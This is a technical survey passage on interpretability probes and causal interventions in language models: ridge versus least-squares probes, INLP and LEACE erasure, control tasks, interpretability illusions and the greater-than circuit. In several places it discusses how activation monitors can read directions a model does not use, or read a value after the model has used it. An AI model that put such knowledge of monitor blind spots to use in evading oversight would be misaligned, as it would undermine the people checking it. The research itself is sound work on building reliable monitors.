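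Partial least squares builds a probe in steps. It finds the unit direction whose coordinate has the greatest covariance with the target, removes that coordinate from the data, and looks for the next such direction. After a chosen number of steps, it fits ordinary least squares to the coordinates it has found. del Val, Berrendero and Suárez (2023), in *Relation between PLS and OLS regression in terms of the eigenvalue distribution*, write the squared covariance as a product:

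covariance² = (variance along the direction) × (correlation with the target)² × (variance of the target)

Partial least squares finds directions along which the activations both vary a lot and track the target, whereas principal component analysis uses only variance. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) uses partial least squares for that reason. Seven directions in the 5,120-dimensional activations of Llama 2 13B were enough to predict birth years with an R² of 0.91.

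The number of steps plays much the same role as λ. Del Val and colleagues show that partial least squares moves towards the ordinary least-squares answer as the number of steps increases, and eventually reaches it.

### Why least squares favors quiet directions

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see one direction at a time. Subtract the average from every activation and every birth year, so that b drops out, and use the principal components as axes. Coordinates along different principal components are uncorrelated, so the fitting problem splits into a separate problem for each one. Let z_j be person j's coordinate along one component, f_j the person's birth year and n the number of people. The weight w on that component minimises:

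L(w) = Σ (w z_j − f_j)² + λw²

At the minimum the derivative is zero:

2 Σ z_j (w z_j − f_j) + 2λw = 0

Solving for w gives Σ z_j f_j / (Σ z_j² + λ), and dividing the top and bottom by n gives:

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

Without a penalty, the probe's weight on a direction is the covariance between the target and the activations along that direction, divided by the variance of those activations. In a finite sample, even a direction unrelated to birth year has some covariance with the target by chance, typically about σ_v σ_f / √n, where σ_v is the standard deviation along the direction and σ_f is that of the target. The weight on such a direction is then about σ_f / (σ_v √n), which grows without limit as σ_v approaches zero.

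Suppose that n is 8,000 and the birth years have been rescaled to a variance of 1. This invented example has one direction that really tracks birth year and two that don't:

| Direction | Variance | Covariance in the sample | Weight with λ = 0 | Weight with λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Quiet noise | 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |
| Loud noise | 10,000 | 1.1 | 0.00011 | 0.00011 |

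Without a penalty, the quiet noise gets more than four times the weight of the real direction, so the probe points 77 degrees away from that direction. An interchange along the probe would transfer only about 5 percent of the difference between two people's real coordinates. With λ = 10,000, λ/n is 1.25. This has little effect where the variance is 4, but it is 12,500 times the variance of the quiet noise, so the noise's weight falls to almost zero.

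The problem is hard to detect from the bad probe's accuracy. Coordinates along the quiet direction have a standard deviation of only 0.01, so even a weight of 1.1 changes the typical prediction by about 0.01, compared with 0.5 for the real direction. Accuracy suffers when there are many such directions. With 8,000 people, 4,000 noise directions can together fit about half of the variance that the real directions leave unexplained, which makes the probe look better than it is.

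Too large a penalty causes the opposite problem. As λ grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances, so the probe's direction approaches the one that partial least squares finds in its first step. Chance covariance is larger along louder directions, and in the example the loud noise has a covariance of 1.1, against 1 for the real direction. One step of partial least squares would therefore put slightly more weight on loud noise than on the real direction. Two steps would put nearly all the weight on the real direction, and a third would return the ordinary least-squares answer, including the weight of 1.1 on quiet noise. Both the penalty and the number of steps therefore need intermediate values.

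### Testing the fitted directions

Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues compared least squares, ridge regression with about a dozen values of λ, and DAS on the same activations. They used two models for which they knew what the output should be after an edit.

One model was a small four-layer transformer with 64-dimensional activations, which other researchers had trained on sequences from a random process called Mess3. The process moves between three hidden states and emits one of three symbols at each step, so each symbol is a clue to the hidden state. Anyone who knows the rules of the process can calculate the exact probability of each hidden state from the symbols so far. These three probabilities are called the belief state, and they determine the best possible prediction of the next symbol.

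Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues ran all 9,840 sequences of one to eight symbols through the network and fitted probes to the belief state. They then edited the activations in 20 small steps, just enough to move the probe's reading to a chosen belief. They repeated this for 496 target beliefs from three starting points and compared the network's predictions with the correct ones for each target.

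The other model, Llama-2-7B, completed "was born in 19" prompts for 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. The people came from the Wikidata records that Heinzerling and Inui had already used to steer birth years. The probes read the activation at the last token of the name in layer 8, where interventions had worked best. After each interchange, the researchers averaged the ten possible next digits, weighted by the model's probabilities, to get an expected decade. If the model split its probability equally between 2 and 4, for example, the expected decade would be 3.

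In the table, probe loss is the mean squared error of the readout. Intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the model's output after the edit and the correct output. For Llama-2-7B, the model's output is the expected decade and the correct output is the source person's decade.

| Model | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
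| Mess3 transformer | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Mess3 transformer | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Mess3 transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

In both models, the most accurate probe was the worst at identifying the direction the model uses. In Llama-2-7B, the least-squares probe had an intervention loss of 13.7, or a typical miss of 3.7 decades, which was no better than making no edit. Ridge regression reduced the miss to 2.7 decades and DAS to 2.5. The ridge probe achieved about 90 percent of DAS's reduction in loss, even though it was fitted only to birth years and DAS was trained on interventions.

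The angles are strong evidence that the two methods found related directions. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are almost always within 3 degrees of a right angle, so choosing the best of a dozen penalties could not produce an angle of 26.3 degrees by luck. The least-squares probe's angle of 84.7 degrees is close to what chance would give. *When and How Long?* (Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss, 2026) found a similarly wide angle for calendar dates.

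The best ridge probe in Llama-2-7B gives little weight to the highest-variance direction, whose variance of 25,570 is about 6,700 times the variance along the probe. Ridge regression therefore did not succeed just by picking high-variance directions. The covariances also look consistent with the theory. Covariance with birth year was within three standard errors of zero for 3,976 of the 4,096 principal components. Noise alone would put about 11 components outside that range, so the 120 found there suggest that roughly a hundred carry real information about birth year.

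Components that don't affect the output individually might still do so in combination. To check, Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues used DAS to search within the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights and found no direction that changed Llama-2-7B's output. Those components hold only 35 percent of the probe's squared weight, and the rest is spread over thousands of others. The same search in the small transformer covered more than 99.9 percent of the squared weight and also found no direction that changed the output.

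The small transformer's result may be partly a numerical artefact. A single direction, along which the activations have a variance of 10⁻¹⁸, holds 92 percent of the least-squares probe's squared weight. The probes read activations at a normalisation step, which can leave one direction with no real variation, so the tiny variance measured there could be rounding error.

The edits were also very small along the least-squares directions. In Llama-2-7B, two people's coordinates typically differ by about 0.2 along the least-squares probe and 2.8 along the ridge probe. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary variation along the least-squares direction doesn't affect the answer, though a much larger edit might. Only ordinary variation matters for a monitor, since that is all it reads. Large edits can also give misleading results, because they create activations that the model would never produce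 on its own.

### Why held-out accuracy caught only one bad probe

Testing a probe on new data is the standard check for overfitting, and in Llama-2-7B it revealed that the least-squares probe had overfitted. Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues refitted the probes on 80 percent of the people and tested them on the rest. The least-squares probe's loss rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28.

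The jump is as large as textbook theory predicts from chance covariance. A probe with 4,096 weights, trained on 6,400 people, can fit by chance 64 percent of the variance it cannot really predict. The training loss of 0.05 is the remaining 36 percent, so the total unpredictable variance is about 0.14. On new people, the weight the probe puts on noise adds error, which raises the expected loss to roughly 0.14/0.36, or 0.39.

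In the small transformer, the least-squares probe passed the same test. Its loss on held-out sequences was 0.00043, less than a tenth of the ridge probe's 0.0049, yet edits along its directions still had almost no effect. Held-out data can reveal only covariance that does not recur in new samples. With just 64 entries per activation and thousands of sequences, the fit is much less likely to be misled by chance covariance. The quiet directions must carry some information about the belief state that recurs across samples but does not affect the network's output. Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues do not establish where that information comes from.

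*Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models*, a 2018 review on brain imaging, explains that a measurement that carries no information about the signal can still get a large weight if it cancels noise in another measurement. Suppose one entry of an activation is the signal plus noise, and a second entry is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, both in the data used for fitting and in new data, so least squares gives the second entry a weight of −1. If the noise is strong, activations also vary relatively little along the direction this probe finds. A network that reads only the first entry would not use the subtraction that makes the probe accurate.

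Neuroscientists often deal with this by converting the weights into an activation pattern. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the formula, which multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the activations. For a least-squares probe, the result is each entry's covariance with the target, so the noise-only entry gets 0. Partial least squares finds the same direction in its first step, and both are vulnerable to high-variance noise. Anyone with access to a language model's activations can test a candidate direction directly by editing them, which brain-imaging researchers usually cannot do with the activity they measure.

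### Limits of the evidence for ridge regression

The derivation shows why an unpenalized probe is likely to go wrong, but not that a penalized probe will find a direction the model uses. The evidence for that comes from the small transformer and from one quantity at one layer of one language model. Control of the language model was only partial, since even after the best edit the result typically missed the target by 2.5 decades on a ten-decade scale. This may be because the model stores birth year along several directions or a curve, or recalls it again at later layers.

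Choosing λ also required causal data. As λ increased, the ridge probe's loss on the fitting data rose steadily, while its intervention loss fell and then rose again. Anyone choosing by fit alone would have picked λ = 0, the worst choice for interventions. Choosing by held-out accuracy would have led to some penalty in Llama-2-7B, though not necessarily the best one. In the small transformer, the least-squares probe had higher held-out accuracy than the ridge probe that worked. Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues recommend trying a range of penalties and keeping the one whose interventions come closest to the correct output. This requires prompts for which a researcher knows what the output should be after the intervention. They also chose λ and trained DAS on the same data they used for the main comparison, so the reported losses for both may be slightly lower than they would be on new people.

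The theory covers probes for continuous quantities, but some of it probably carries over to the yes-or-no probes that many monitors use. *Continuum directions for supervised dimension reduction* (Jung, 2016) shows that with two classes, partial least squares corresponds to the difference between the class averages, and ordinary least squares to the linear discriminant, which adjusts that difference for the variance in each direction. Ridge regression lies between the two. The linear discriminant divides by small variances just as least squares does, so it should also give too much weight to low-variance noise. But most yes-or-no probes use logistic regression, which neither the derivation nor the experiments cover.

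*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compares three such probes on Llama-3.1-8B, which had to choose between conflicting instructions. The probes gave geometrically distinct directions. In predicting the model's choice from its activations, the plain difference between averages reached a balanced accuracy of 0.81, logistic regression 0.92 and a difference adjusted for covariance 0.97. These scores come from different layers, so the fitting method may not explain all of the difference between them.

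### Control tasks

A flexible probe may also learn a task by itself from almost any input. Control tasks are an older safeguard against this. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Their control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. The tags mean nothing, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

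They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on parts of speech and 71.2 percent on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The network's score on parts of speech is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn random tags almost as well. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. A penalty on large weights could also raise selectivity, but dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes at the time, mostly didn't.

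For a numeric target, researchers can shuffle the numbers among the inputs. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) does this ten times, averages the errors, and reports how far the real probe improves on them:

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task) / (error on the control task)

The least-squares probe for birth years would do well on this check. With 4,096 weights and 8,000 people, least squares should reach a loss of about 0.49 on shuffled years, compared with 0.067 on the real ones, which is an 86 percent reduction in error. The expected reduction on held-out people is also about 86 percent. The shuffled control confirms that the activations contain birth years, but it does not reveal that edits along the probe's direction leave the model's answer unchanged.

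Shuffling labels across the whole dataset can also miss a shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the study's controls therefore shuffles labels only among activations at the same position. The probes' AUC was still higher than this control's by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. A birth-year probe may need a similar control for nationality or profession if either is related to birth year in the dataset.

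Control tasks can also make a sound probe look unselective. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that prompts the model for the property instead of training a separate classifier on its activations. The method learned random tags with 74 percent accuracy, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had found the opposite. The usual interpretation of a control score assumes that the model contributes nothing to learning random tags, which may be false.

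Fitting a probe cannot show whether the model uses the information the probe reads, whatever labels are chosen. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained small models on sequences of nested brackets, where the correct closing bracket depends on the most recent open one. Probes could read that bracket, the depth of nesting and the distance between brackets. Deleting the directions for depth and distance barely affected performance, but blocking attention to the most recent open bracket made it collapse.

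## What swapping and deleting directions can prove

If researchers delete a direction and the model's answers stay the same, as happened with bracket depth, the model may not use the quantity, or it may still read it from another part of the activation. Swapping a direction can change the answer even when the model doesn't normally use that direction, because the swap can act through a part of the network that plays no role in ordinary runs. Both kinds of experiment need controls to show which direction a model uses.

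### Sufficiency and necessity

Interchanges test whether a coordinate is sufficient, meaning that changing it is enough to change the answer. Researchers usually run ablations to test whether a coordinate is necessary, meaning that the model cannot answer correctly without it.

A model can need a number even if swapping one copy of it doesn't change the answer, and the reverse can also happen. For example, a model that averages ten copies of a birth year needs the year, but swapping one copy would move the average by only a tenth of the difference between the two years, which might not change the answer.

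Yuhang Jiang's experiments in *Refit the Probe* include what looks like the reverse case, where a whole activation was sufficient to set a model's answer but the direction found by a probe did not seem to be necessary. The model was Mamba-130M, a small language model that carries a running memory forward instead of using attention. Jiang fine-tuned it to report, after each bit of a string, whether the number of ones so far was odd or even (the parity). In a layer near the end of the network, Jiang replaced the whole activation at one token with one from a different string. This moved the score for the other string's answer 97.5 percent of the way to its value in that string's own run. But deleting the probe's direction never reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by more than 0.2 percent at any layer.

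### The refit objection

Jiang argues that such a deletion doesn't remove the quantity, so it cannot test whether the model needs the quantity. Suppose an activation h = (y, y) holds the number y in both of its entries.

1. Fit a probe. One that reads only the first entry is perfectly accurate.
2. Delete its direction, which turns (y, y) into (0, y). The old probe now gives the same reading for every input.
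3. Fit a new probe to the edited activations. It reads the second entry and is perfectly accurate again.

Suppose a model's activations store the same number in two entries, and an experiment deletes the first. The model's accuracy collapses if its later layers read the first entry, and doesn't change if they read the second. The second entry still holds the number in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model could answer without the number.

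For a numeric target, the condition for a complete deletion is simple. Let c be the list of covariances between y and each entry of the activation. Deleting a unit direction v changes the list to:

c − (v·c) v

This is zero only if v points along c. A least-squares probe usually points in a different direction, because it divides covariances by variances, so deleting its direction leaves some linear information about the number. In the two-copy example, c points along (1, 1). A ridge probe would point the same way, because it would weight both copies equally, so deleting its direction would remove both.

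Jiang tested how often deletions fail in practice, using three tasks: computing parity, tracking the result of successive rearrangements of three objects (which has six possible values), and tracking how many brackets are open at each point in a sequence. Because the number of open brackets is a count, it is the closest of the three to what a number monitor would read. Jiang trained transformers, two versions of Mamba and two older recurrent designs (LSTM and GRU) four times each on every task. These 60 networks were small, with four layers and 128 entries per activation.

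In 58 of the 60, a probe fitted after the deletion came within 0.02 of the original accuracy. In the bracket-depth transformers, accuracy was 1.000 before and after the deletion. A probe for eleven possible depths has ten independent directions, and the depth was still readable after all ten were deleted.

If deleting a direction lowers the model's accuracy much more than other deletions would, that can show that the model depends on the direction, which is what matters for a monitor that reads it. Jiang is right, however, that neither a large drop nor a small one shows whether the model needs the quantity. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, compared deletions in Chameleon-7B, a model of both text and images. They deleted the direction between its average text-token and average image-token embeddings.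 Accuracy on navigation puzzles written in plain text fell by 27.6 points, while accuracy on logic puzzles rose by 5.6. Deleting any of 101 random directions had no comparable effect, and neither did deleting directions chosen to remove as much variance. The model's navigation therefore depends on something along that direction, whether or not the deletion removed all of the model's spatial information.

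A small drop in performance after deletion is much harder to interpret. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied a 27-million-parameter network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes by repeatedly updating its internal state. Probes could read the puzzles' constraints with about 90 percent accuracy, but deleting the probes' directions did no more harm than deleting random ones. They conclude that the network does not use this information to solve the puzzles. The refit objection applies here, because the network may still use the same information along other directions, unless newly fitted probes also fail on the edited states.

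Deleting the probe's direction may also have little effect because activations vary too little along it. This happened with Mamba-130M on parity, where activations varied no more along that direction than along a random one, so Jiang treats the tiny drop from deleting it as uninformative.

### Erasing every readable direction

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) deals with extra copies by repeating the deletion. It fits a probe, deletes that probe's direction, fits another probe to what remains, and continues until no linear probe does better than chance. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses INLP to erase a property from a model's activations and then measures how the model's behavior changes.

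Jiang compared each erased subspace with a random subspace of the same size. The table shows how much of the model's above-chance accuracy each deletion removed. The bottom four rows cover fine-tuned language models with 768 entries per activation.

| Task | Model | Directions deleted (average) | Loss from erased subspace | Loss from random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Small transformer | 96 | 95% | 0.1% |
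| Parity | Small Mamba | 72 | 46% | 0% |
| Rearrangements | Small transformer | 96 | 97% | 4% |
| Rearrangements | Small Mamba | 97 | 97% | 1% |
| Bracket depth | Small transformer | 32 | 83% | 4% |
| Bracket depth | Small Mamba | 32 | 56% | 3% |
| Bracket depth | Small LSTM | 32 | 57% | 28% |
| Parity | Pythia-160M | 140 | 71% | 2% |
| Parity | Mamba-130M | 255 | 89% | 1% |
| Bracket depth | Pythia-160M | 256 | 92% | 42% |
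| Bracket depth | Mamba-130M | 256 | 71% | 10% |

For parity and rearrangements, erasing the subspace reverses the earlier result. Deleting a single direction had lowered the small networks' performance by at most 4.9 percent, which suggested that they barely used the readable information. Erasing the subspace lowered performance by 78 to 98 percent in nine of the ten combinations of task and design, while erasing random subspaces lowered it by at most 3.9 percent.

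The evidence is weaker for bracket depth, the only true count. After 100 deletions in the small networks, new probes still got 31 to 45 percent of depths right, against 9 percent by chance. Deleting random subspaces of that size also did heavy damage, so the table gives the results for 32 directions. In the language models, probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs before Jiang's limit of 256 directions, so complete erasure might have done more damage.

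The small Mamba networks on parity are the exception among the ten. In one of them, new probes were right 51.4 percent of the time after 23 deletions, close to the 50 percent expected by chance, yet the network solved the task as well as before. Jiang made the deletions in the last layer, so no later layer could have recomputed the parity. The output stage must have used it in a form that the new probes did not detect. A quantity can therefore still be present when new probes do no better than chance.

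Jiang also compared layers. In Pythia-160M, the probe for bracket depth was most accurate at the last of the 12 layers, but deleting its direction did the most damage four layers earlier. In Mamba-130M, the probe was 99.0 percent accurate at the last layer, where deleting its direction worsened performance by 0.7 percent, compared with 46 percent four layers earlier. Each deletion removed a single direction, so the results show where the model is sensitive to the probe's direction rather than where it needs the count. Still, a monitor placed at the layer with the most accurate probe could be reading the number after the model has finished using it.

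LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces the repeated deletions with one formula. For a single numeric target:

new h = h − c × [w·(h − m)] / (w·c)

Here m is the average activation, w holds the weights of the least-squares probe, and c is the list of covariances from before. The term w·(h − m) is the probe's reading minus its average, and the edit moves each activation along c until that difference is zero. The covariance between y and the new activation is c − c(w·c)/(w·c), which is zero, so no linear probe fitted by least squares can do better than predicting the average. In the two-copy example with an average year of 1950, LEACE turns (1980, 1980) into (1950, 1950). LEACE changes the activations the least, in mean squared distance, of all linear edits that remove the covariance.

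LEACE can leave much of the information about a number in the activations if the model encodes the number along a curve. Suppose evenly spaced years from 1900 to 2000 lie on the curve (z, z²), with z = (year − 1950)/50. LEACE sets the first entry to 0 and leaves the second unchanged, because z² has no covariance with z. The edited activations for 1920 and 1980 are then identical, but a later layer can still distinguish either from 1950.

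### Swaps that open an unused path

An interchange can succeed along a direction that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example with a tiny network that copies its input x. The network computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second value plus the third. Only the third value carries x to the output. The first varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

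The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves out the third value. With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, interchanging the coordinate along v changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if x had changed to 5. The swap works because the first hidden value differs between the two runs and the second affects the output. A probe could also read x perfectly along v, so a direction can be decodable and pass an interchange test even though the network doesn't use it in ordinary runs.

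MLP layers can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP turns 3,072 neuron values into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of variation among the neurons have no effect on later layers. Makelov and colleagues tested the model on short stories in which, for example, Mary and John go to a store, John gives milk to someone, and the model has to name Mary. They used DAS to look for a direction encoding which name came first, both in the neurons of one MLP and in the residual stream after the same layer. Earlier work had found that this MLP matters little for the task. In the table, a shift of 100 percent would reduce the model's average preference for the right name to zero.

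| What they swapped | Shift towards the wrong name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: DAS direction without the part later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: whole activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream: DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: DAS direction without the part the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

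The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the ignored part, and swapping the whole MLP activation slightly helped the right answer. The test stories used new names, places and templates, so overfitting doesn't explain this. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything earlier layers computed at a token passes through it.

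Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such directions illusions. They think these directions reflect how the network responds to edits. They also show that a good direction can fail the test of removing the part that the output ignores. In the copying network, the accepted direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the swap then gives 1.8 instead of 5.

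The same calculation for the misleading direction v gives 2.6, so the test makes the wrong direction look better than the right one. Rescaling the remaining vectors to length 1 makes both results exactly 5. So the test can't identify the right direction in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the hidden values can swap the two directions' roles, so the dispute has to be settled with evidence from real models.

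Wu and colleagues regard 4.2 percent of answers flipped as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so a single component that moves the model's preference halfway is important. They also reported similar directions for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, including some that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues point out that Makelov's team trained and tested each of these directions on the same single pair of facts, which shows little about how the model recalls facts in general.

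The two groups mostly agree on the measurements. In Wu and colleagues' runs, swaps in the residual stream gave the predicted answer 70 percent of the time, and swaps in the MLP did so 4 percent of the time. The success with random weights and the failure of the whole-MLP swap make it hard to believe that the MLP direction is part of how GPT-2 does the task. Better evidence for a birth-year direction would be a residual-stream swap that works on new people, along with a swap of the whole activation that changes the answer in the same way.

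### Activations outside the natural range

An edited activation combines parts of two runs in a way the model may never produce by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this is almost unavoidable. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r centered at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from an activation at (r, 0) and the second from one at (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the center and outside the disc. They also found that three common methods, including a version of DAS, produce unnatural activations in practice.

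When a model encodes numbers along a curved path, swapping a single direction can produce an activation that doesn't correspond to any number. For example, on the path (z, z²), 1920 is at (−0.6, 0.36) and 1950 is at (0, 0). Replacing only the first coordinate of 1920 with that of 1950 gives (0, 0.36), which isn't on the path. If the model then gives a strange answer, the reason may be that its later layers received contradictory information, rather than that the direction is wrong.

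The departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. But Grant and colleagues constructed a network in which adding the average difference between two classes produces the intended output by activating a unit that is inactive for every natural input. In an extension of the example, the same edit produces the intended class in some contexts and a third class in others, so testing an edit on a single kind of prompt could miss the wrong result.

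As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS that pulls each edited activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a seven-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced how far edited activations departed from natural ones without making the swaps less accurate. In a synthetic task, training on the penalty alone also produced directions that transferred better to new classes. They caution that smaller departures do not rule out hidden pathways.

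Swapping the coordinate between two real people at least keeps it within its usual range. Grant and colleagues cite experiments that multiply a feature by as much as 15, which makes the model much more likely to be responding to something unnatural. Ablation can also push the coordinate outside its usual range, because 0 may be far from its average. Setting the coordinate to its average instead reduces this risk.

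### Later layers that compensate

Even a complete deletion can leave the answer unchanged if later layers compensate for it. Makelov and colleagues point to earlier work in which normally inactive components took effect after researchers ablated another component. GPT-2 Small has such backup heads for the task with Mary and John. If researchers delete a birth year at one layer, later layers might likewise retrieve it from the person's name.

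Refitting a probe at the edited layer would not detect a backup in later components, because the year is missing at that layer. Researchers can instead fit probes at later layers while the edit is in place. They can also hold the later components at their outputs from an unedited run, so that they cannot compensate for the deletion. If the answer changes only when these components are held fixed, the model normally uses the deleted direction but has a backup.

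### Measuring how well an edit works

Before interpreting a change in the output, researchers can check whether an edit did what they intended. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, score edits with separate probes trained on other data. Completeness measures how close the probe's reading of the target property is to the intended one. For a deletion, the intended reading gives every value the same probability. Selectivity measures how little the reading of another property changes. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

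reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

They tested BERT, an older language model, on sentences like "The boy with the keys locks the door" with the verb hidden. The target was whether the subject is singular or plural, and the other property was whether the noun just before the verb is. These are the best scores for four of their six methods at the last layer:

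| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Changes the value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Changes the value, non-linear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Deletes the value, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Deletes the value, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the activation across their boundaries instead of deleting the directions. Both methods use the same directions, so the difference in reliability comes from how they edit the activation. The non-linear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12.

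Part of the gap may come from how the interventions are scored. The subject of every English sentence is either singular or plural, so the scoring probes never saw an activation without the property and may give arbitrary readings on one. Canby and colleagues consider this a problem with deletion itself. A swap corresponds to an ordinary sentence, such as one with "boys" instead of "boy". Deletion has the same problem with birth years, since every person has one. Deleting the year tests what the model would do with a person who has no birth year, whereas a swap tests what it would do with a different year.

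These experiments test two-valued properties, not numbers. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, again with grammatical properties. It compares only methods that change a value, so it doesn't show whether deletion is equally unreliable in newer models.

### Controls for each experiment

For a number direction, these are the conclusions that each intervention supports and the controls it needs:

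| Intervention | If the answer changes as predicted | If the answer stays the same | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange of a whole activation | That layer and position hold enough information to set the answer | The information may be at other positions, or arrive later | Source runs with the same answer |
| Interchange along one direction | Changing the coordinate is enough to change the answer, perhaps through an unused path | The model may ignore the direction, or other copies may outweigh it | Random directions, new prompts, the residual stream, a check for unnatural activations |
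| Ablation of one direction | The answer depends on something along the direction | The quantity may survive along other directions | A refitted probe, random directions with similar variance |
| Erasure of a subspace (INLP or LEACE) | The model needs something in what the edit removed | The model may not need the quantity there, may read it non-linearly, or may recover it later | Accuracy of new probes, random subspaces of equal size, probes at later layers |

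## How a model compares two numbers written in its prompt

A comparison is easiest to trace from the digits to the answer when the numbers are written in the prompt, because researchers can check every value they read from the activations against the text.

### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences about how long something lasted. One sentence, about a war that began in 1732, stopped at "to the year 17", leaving the model to predict the next two digits. The war should end after 1732, so a sensible prediction is 33 or higher. The researchers took the total probability the model gave to years after the start year and subtracted the total it gave to all other years. GPT-2 Small scored 81.7 percent.

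They then searched for a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to do the task. In the circuit they found, attention heads copy the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs in the last four of the 12 layers raise the probability of later years. To test the circuit, they gave it normal sentences and gave the rest of the network sentences whose start year ended in 01, which pushes the model towards wrong answers. The score was still 72.7 percent. When they swapped the inputs, it fell to −36.6 percent.

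GPT-2 also uses the same circuit when the correct answer is an earlier year. If the prompt gives the year a war ended and leaves the year it started for the model to fill in, GPT-2 predicts a later year.

In the activations entering these MLPs, the start years lay in order along a curve. Hanna and colleagues suspected that the MLPs use this layout, but wrote that their experiments "struggle to prove this causally". Deleting the principal components that showed the curve changed the score very little. Using LEACE to erase the linearly readable year from the heads' outputs lowered the score only to 64.7 percent. The MLPs may have used the year in a non-linear form that LEACE does not remove.

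### Two numbers on one plane

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) revisits the problem in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers and 3,584 entries per activation. The prompt asks for a single answer, gives "The maximum of 12 and 4 is 12" as an example, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". The model answers correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers.

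To map the activations, the researchers used 1,000 random pairs of numbers, each in both orders, for a total of 2,000 ordered pairs. They fitted the intervention directions on 128 other examples and tested them on 400 more. Qwen splits numbers into single digits, so they read the activations for each number at its last digit, when the model has processed the whole number. The two numbers always began with different digits, so the first digit of the answer shows which number the model chose.

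They describe the comparison as follows:

1. By the end of layer 13, the activation at the first number encodes that number's size along a direction u.
2. In layer 14, an attention head copies this information to the second number's position, where it lies along a different direction, v₁.
3. The activation there already encodes the second number's size along a direction v₂, and the residual stream adds the two together.
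4. Neurons in the MLPs of layers 14 and 15 compare the two sizes.
5. By the end of layer 15, one direction encodes which number is larger.

After step 3, the part of the activation that matters for the comparison is:

x = v₁ f₁(y₁) + v₂ f₂(y₂)

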